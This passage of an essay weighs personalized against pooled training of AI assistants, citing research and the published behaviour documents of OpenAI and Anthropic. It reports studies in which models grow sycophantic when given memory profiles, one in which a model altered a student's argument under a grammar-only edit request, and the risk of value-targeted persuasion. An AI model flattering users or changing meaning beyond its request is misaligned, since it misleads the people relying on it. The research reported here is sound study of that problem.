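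Cen and Raghavan's procedure for challenging a decision allows for this. A person could first argue that the decision-maker had not met the three conditions. The decision-maker could reply that changing the decision would take too many resources or harm others disproportionately, and the challenger could then propose a better method. S cannot bring a challenge, so a relative would have to do it for her. If the prediction matched her husband's view, her parents could claim that she was an exception, and vice versa. Either claim would be much stronger if it were based on something S had said or written rather than on a general impression of her.

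People who can still make their own decisions could avoid much of this dispute. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting them state in an advance directive whether they would want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. Earp and colleagues welcome a proposal to have a personalized predictor draft the directive. The person would then correct any wrong predictions and approve the final version.

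## What is lost by serving the average, and what by serving each person

S could not tell her doctors that a rule fitted most patients but not her. People who use an AI assistant can usually object, and the assistant can then change what it does. The harm done by a common default therefore depends on how easily people can change it when it doesn't suit them. Serving each person can also do harm, because an assistant that adapts to a person can adapt to that person's mistakes.

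### Nearly everyone is unusual in some way

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who matches no real person particularly well. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and communication style gets an answer that is wrong on all three.

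Suppose a default settles ten unrelated matters, and 70% of people like how it settles each one. A developer who checked each matter separately would find that most people were satisfied, but only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, would like all ten. The average person would be in the minority on three matters, and about one person in twenty would be in the minority on six or more.

Critics who say that pooling erases people mean that it hides their disagreement as well as serving them poorly. When comparisons are anonymous, someone who consistently disagrees with the majority looks the same as someone who chose carelessly. Omar could therefore use the assistant for years without anyone at the company having reason to notice that he dislikes illness metaphors.

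### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls made a related objection to utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But in a society, the person who is harmed may get none of the benefit. Utilitarianism, Rawls wrote, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers now call this distinction the separateness of persons.

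Pooled training resembles what Rawls criticized in utilitarianism, since DPO in effect treats the crowd as one person with average values. But a utilitarian would also object to the result in the college case. There the chatbot, trained on scores that follow the Borda count, leaves each lower-income student 10 points worse off and each of the others 1 point better off, which lowers average welfare.

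Rawls's objection matters most when the average is correct. Suppose aid information is worth 3 points to the 20% of students with lower incomes, and other advice is still worth 1 point to the rest. Other advice now has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.6, so a utilitarian would make it the default, even though each lower-income student would lose 3 points so that each of the others could gain 1.

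If a student can change the default by typing "Can I get help paying for this?", the only loss is the trouble of typing it, and the objection becomes much weaker. But this works only for people who know there is an alternative, know they want it, and get it when they ask. For anyone else, the default is close to a decision somebody else has made. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not know to ask about it, and Ruth may not know what she wants to hear until someone explains what a median survival time is.

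A developer can take the objection seriously without tailoring the system to each person. Rawls himself favoured arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In the college case, that would mean mentioning the grant to every student, and the well-off students would spend a few seconds reading about it. A developer following this approach would choose defaults to suit the people who would lose most from a wrong default and find it hardest to change.

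This stretches Rawls's theory, because he meant his principles for a society's basic institutions and compared people's shares of rights, opportunities and income, not their satisfaction. The approach also requires knowing how much each group could lose, which anonymous comparisons cannot show.

### When writing converges

A default can also change what people say. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, while the other 45 wrote alone. Of those with access, 27 let the model write much of the essay, and the rest used it lightly or not at all.

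The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone (a relative increase, such as from 30% to 51%). Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. A developer who collected only satisfaction ratings would have missed the loss.

The researchers randomized access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may be both more likely to write a neutral essay and more willing to let a model write it.

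A second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after an expert commented on them. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts using the same comments. They then measured how far each revision had moved from its draft, using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions were larger, went in much the same direction, and produced essays unlike any a student had written.

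Asking for lighter edits did not fully prevent this. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, kept the conclusion but wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which undercuts the student's argument. When told to make minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of pronouns and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. Students who revised their own drafts typically changed the frequency of each type of word by less than 5%.

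These experiments do not show that pooled preferences caused the convergence. The text a model first learns from, or the example answers it imitates, could also have caused it. Gârbacea attributes the rise in neutral essays to prolonged exposure to a model, although each participant wrote only one essay on one question. Gârbacea also cites the rise as a sign that aggregated training suppresses diverse viewpoints, but the study did not compare pooled training with personalized training.

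Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, using about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed to a language model. The reviews attributed to a model gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. The researchers also cite a study in which using AI helped individual scientists but hurt science as a whole. Output and citations were three to five times higher for scientists who used AI, while science as a whole covered fewer topics.

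### What common behaviour protects

Some questions need the same answer for everyone. A tax deadline is the same date whether or not a user likes reassurance. A town also needs one speed limit for all its drivers, and an assistant that helps the council choose it has to combine people's preferences. Even with personalization, the council needs a fair way to combine them.

What an assistant writes for its user also affects other people. If Ruth asks for help with a letter telling her daughter some news, Ruth's taste for bluntness is a poor guide to how her daughter should hear it. A user's wish for a defamatory review or a misleading advertisement should count for even less, however accurately the assistant has predicted it.

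Common behaviour also helps people get equal treatment. If two students with the same income ask the college chatbot about costs, it should tell both about the grant, even if one has seemed impatient with paperwork. Otherwise, a guess about personality could cost that student thousands of dollars, and the student would have no way to notice the omission.

A personalized system is also harder to audit. Twenty yes-or-no settings create over a million versions of an assistant. If an auditor tests the versions used by 3,000 randomly chosen people and finds no serious failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of users have a version that fails the test. Among a billion users, that could still be a million people, and they might be the ones with the most unusual profiles. Gârbacea correctly replies that pooled systems already behave inconsistently across users and contexts,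 but an auditor can test a pooled system without access to anybody's profile.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The more an assistant knows about a user, the more of that user's opinions it can agree with.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot for their everyday questions over two weeks. The students asked 90 questions on average. The researchers then had five models respond to stories in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model answered with and without information from a student's conversations, and another language model checked whether the answer suggested that the person asking had done anything wrong. The table shows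 how much more often the models sided with the person when they had a memory profile, a short summary of what the conversations revealed about the student:

| Model | Change in agreement with a memory profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change |

The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the problem. Some of the effect may also have little to do with the individual. Llama 4 Scout agreed 15% more often when the input contained invented conversations that had nothing to do with the student, so a long input may be enough to make some models more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) helps to separate these explanations by comparing a model's answers when it has no description of the user, the right description, and a description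 of somebody as different as possible. If the wrong description raises agreement as much as the right one, knowledge of the person is not the cause.

Jain and colleagues found that access to a student's conversations did make a model's explanations of political issues reflect that student's views more closely, but only if the model could infer those views accurately. In those cases, students rated the explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale of how closely they reflected their own views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. If this pattern holds more widely, models that predict individuals better will also reflect their opinions back to them more often, unless developers train them not to.

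The way an assistant stores information about a user can also affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read a user's earlier conversations with models that used a memory system, which extracts facts from the conversations and saves them. Across five models, all three memory systems tested increased sycophancy, and the extraction step caused a substantial part of the increase. One possible reason is that a summary such as "believes vaccines are risky" keeps the belief but drops the doubts the user expressed about it.

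Stored facts about a user can mislead a model. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases where a model repeats a belief from memory, flatters the user's self-image or defers to the user's expertise. For instance, if the assistant remembers that Ruth was a nurse, it might accept an outdated claim she makes about a drug. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether models will confirm "memories" that were never stored.

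Even a preference unrelated to the facts can make an answer less accurate. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested fourteen models on factual questions with and without a user's preferences in the input. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, the strongest models tested, got wrong 5% of the questions they had answered correctly without the preferences. Smaller models, with around 7 billion parameters, sometimes got more than 20% of such questions wrong.

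A model may also, by chance, fail a question it answered correctly before, so the fairest comparison is with a second attempt without preferences. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt will get about 5% of its earlier successes wrong on the next. The figure for small models is harder to explain this way. Okite and colleagues also found that errors depended on the type of preference, which random inconsistency would not explain. Their two-stage method for applying preferences improved robustness by 25% on average, so better design can prevent some of these errors. The decline on safety and reasoning tests after training on one user's choices is a related problem.

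### Persuasion, privacy and fixed values

A system that can identify a person's values can also identify which arguments are likely to persuade them. An assistant could present the same expensive treatment to Ruth as a way to stay independent and to another patient as a duty to the family. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, whose system favours the two relevant values that a user cares about most, expect its answers to be more persuasive to that user. They argue that no change to the method can remove this risk, because the capability that creates it also makes the answers useful. The effect may be modest so far, since human readers noticed only a small difference between the personalized answers and ordinary ones.

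Gârbacea also worries that a system could slowly change what people want in ways that benefit its owner, and then satisfy the new preferences as if the users had formed them independently. Some people oppose personalization for this reason, and she replies that a common default also influences people, by making them more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues' results support her on that point. But a common default applies the same pressure to everyone, so researchers can study it from outside. If an assistant manipulates each person differently, that person may be the only one who sees the message.

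Serving each person also requires personal data. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system needs the user's value profile every time it answers, and the terms on which people provided those profiles did not allow publication. A system can infer things that a user never disclosed. Gârbacea notes that preferences about style and content can reveal political views, health problems or sexual orientation. Wrong inferences can also do harm, since the user may not know that the system has made them.

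A system could also keep people's preferences from changing, a risk Gârbacea calls value lock-in. Suppose Ben prefers blunt answers, but each time he sees a gentle one, there is a 10% chance that he comes to prefer gentle answers. If 20 of his next 40 answers are gentle, there is an 88% chance that he changes his mind. If the assistant has learned that he likes blunt answers and shows him only two gentle ones, the chance is 19%. His later choices will then seem to confirm what the assistant learned, although he has had little opportunity to change.

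The evidence for lock-in is weaker than the evidence for flattery because it rests mainly on reasoning about how people's values develop. Studying lock-in directly would mean following people for years. A pooled system could have a similar effect on a whole culture if people copy its style and developers train the next model on those people's writing.

### Bounded personalization

Gârbacea's solution is bounded personalization, which means adapting a system to each user on some matters while keeping its behaviour the same for all on others. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) had earlier proposed a policy framework for the same purpose. Gârbacea divides behaviour into three categories:

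| Category | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate to personalize | Tone, length, format, technical level | The effects are mainly on the user |
| Personalize only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users | Adapting could reinforce harmful patterns |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to others | The effects reach other people or endanger the user |

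The safeguards include letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and exposing them to views they don't share. When it is unclear what someone wants, the system should ask.

This scheme handles the easy examples well. Omar can have his answers without metaphors, and the tax deadline stays the same for everyone. But the categories overlap in practice. Abdulhai and colleagues found that editing a text's style changed its argument, and Okite and colleagues found that preferences could change whether an answer was correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a setting for tone affects only tone, but could check by asking the same factual questions under many settings and seeing whether the answers stay the same.

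Ruth's prognosis is also hard to classify. An answer could begin with the half of patients who live longer than eight months or the half who die sooner, and the order could affect whether she accepts more chemotherapy. The choice arguably falls into all three categories, because it is a matter of emphasis, which Gârbacea would let users control, but also involves a sensitive subject and safety-critical information.

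### Does anybody end up worse off?

Gârbacea claims that personalization is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. She says it serves users with minority preferences much better and users who agree with the majority just as well as before.

This would be true if the system knew what everyone wanted, but it has to infer preferences from noisy choices. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users prefer the default and 100 prefer an alternative. As in earlier examples, each choice matches the user's settled preference 80% of the time, and errors are independent. The table shows what happens if the system switches a user to the alternative after one, two or three choices in a row in its favour, and otherwise keeps the default:

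| Choices required | Minority users who gain | Majority users who lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 180 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 51 | 7 |

Requiring more choices protects the majority but helps fewer people in the minority. With two or three choices, more people gain than lose, but somebody loses in every row. The system could reduce these losses, and come closer to a Pareto improvement, by telling users what it has inferred and letting them reverse it. Users who never notice the change would still lose out.

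Results from real users also count against the claim. On the Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, three personalized reward models predicted people's choices less accurately than a pooled model did, so at least some users would have been better off with the pooled model. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15% to 30% better than others, but an average gain doesn't rule out losses for some users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that personalization benefits all users, and their evidence is stronger because their method improved results even for the kinds of values that were hardest to serve. However, an improvement for a group of people with similar values can hide losses for some of its members, and the study measured which values the answers expressed, not whether people were better off.

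Serving each person can also harm people outside the conversation. If everyone's assistant explains an election in terms the user already accepts, each user may be satisfied, but all of them may find it harder to argue with their neighbours. Gârbacea discusses this risk herself, which makes it hard to claim that nobody is worse off.

More plausibly, well-designed personalization could help the minority a lot and harm the majority only a little. But anyone who defends it for that reason is weighing one person's gain against another's loss, as utilitarians do. The seven people in the last row could reasonably ask why they should be made worse off to help the other 51. A good answer would be that their loss is small and they can easily undo it. The majority could give the minority the same answer in defense of a common default, so the dispute depends on which group would find it easier to notice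 a bad fit and correct it.

### Who draws the line?

Deciding which behaviours should be personal and which common is a value judgement. Gârbacea bases the distinction on whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects other people, but people disagree about what counts as an effect on others. A parent who asks for arguments against vaccination may see the question as a family matter, while a public health official will think of the child and the child's classmates. Some people would want an assistant to refuse to mock their religion for any user, and others would regard that as a matter of taste. Somebody also has to decide which claims are settled enough to count as facts.

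Gârbacea proposes to make the boundary legitimate through open deliberation and decisions that people can challenge. This is reasonable, but any such process must turn many people's views into one rule. She begins her case by arguing, citing Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. If she is right, there is no neutral way to set the boundary either. Personalization leaves fewer questions that need a collective answer, but those that remain, such as what counts as harm, are among the most disputed.

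This difficulty isn't a reason to give up on bounds. Legal systems face it too, and people can accept a law they voted against if the procedure was fair and they can try to change it. The comparison suggests asking whether an AI company's rules are public, who had a say in them, and how someone who disagrees can challenge them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI released a new version of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

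The rules in the Model Spec have different levels of authority. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that only the document itself can set rules at the highest level, called root. Users can override user-level rules by asking explicitly. Guidelines are weaker defaults that can be overridden without an explicit request, for example when the context suggests that the user wants something else. In the *Model Spec* (October 2025), OpenAI also committed that personalization in products such as ChatGPT would never override anything above a guideline.

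The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec removes most of the detailed style guidance so that style can follow each user's preferences. Objectivity remains a stronger default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user may ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what the user would probably like to hear.

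KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the Model Spec's new rules on memory. The model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference, and it should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. The rules also bar the model from using information in the wrong setting. For example, if a user once told the model that she was pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

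Gârbacea sorts behaviour mainly by subject, while OpenAI also considers how the model learned of a preference. The experiments on flattery support OpenAI's approach, because three of the five models in Jain and colleagues' study became more agreeable when given a profile, though no one had asked them to. But the approach favours people who know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant cannot ask about it, so the chatbot has to mention it by default or infer that the student needs it.

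OpenAI also addresses the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, such as before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, an assistant could explain to Ruth what a median is before asking what she wants to know, but it could not ignore her answer even if it expected her to regret it.

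Anthropic relies less on detailed rules. Its *Claude’s new constitution* argues that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in unforeseen situations. The company therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, for some high-stakes behaviour, and otherwise wants the model to apply broad principles with judgement. *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) lets users adjust some defaults. For example, they can ask for harsh feedback or crude language, and can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, unless there are signs of risk. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict these choices.

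A model that uses judgement may serve somebody like Omar better, because no one has to foresee his objection and write a rule for it. But his family or an auditor would find it harder to predict what the model will do. With either document, a company decides where users' control ends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so users may have more or less control than it describes.

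Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Ruth could present a difficult case by asking to hear only the hopeful half of her prognosis. Every sentence in the answer could be true, with the emphasis she asked for, but she might come away believing she has longer to live than she probably does.
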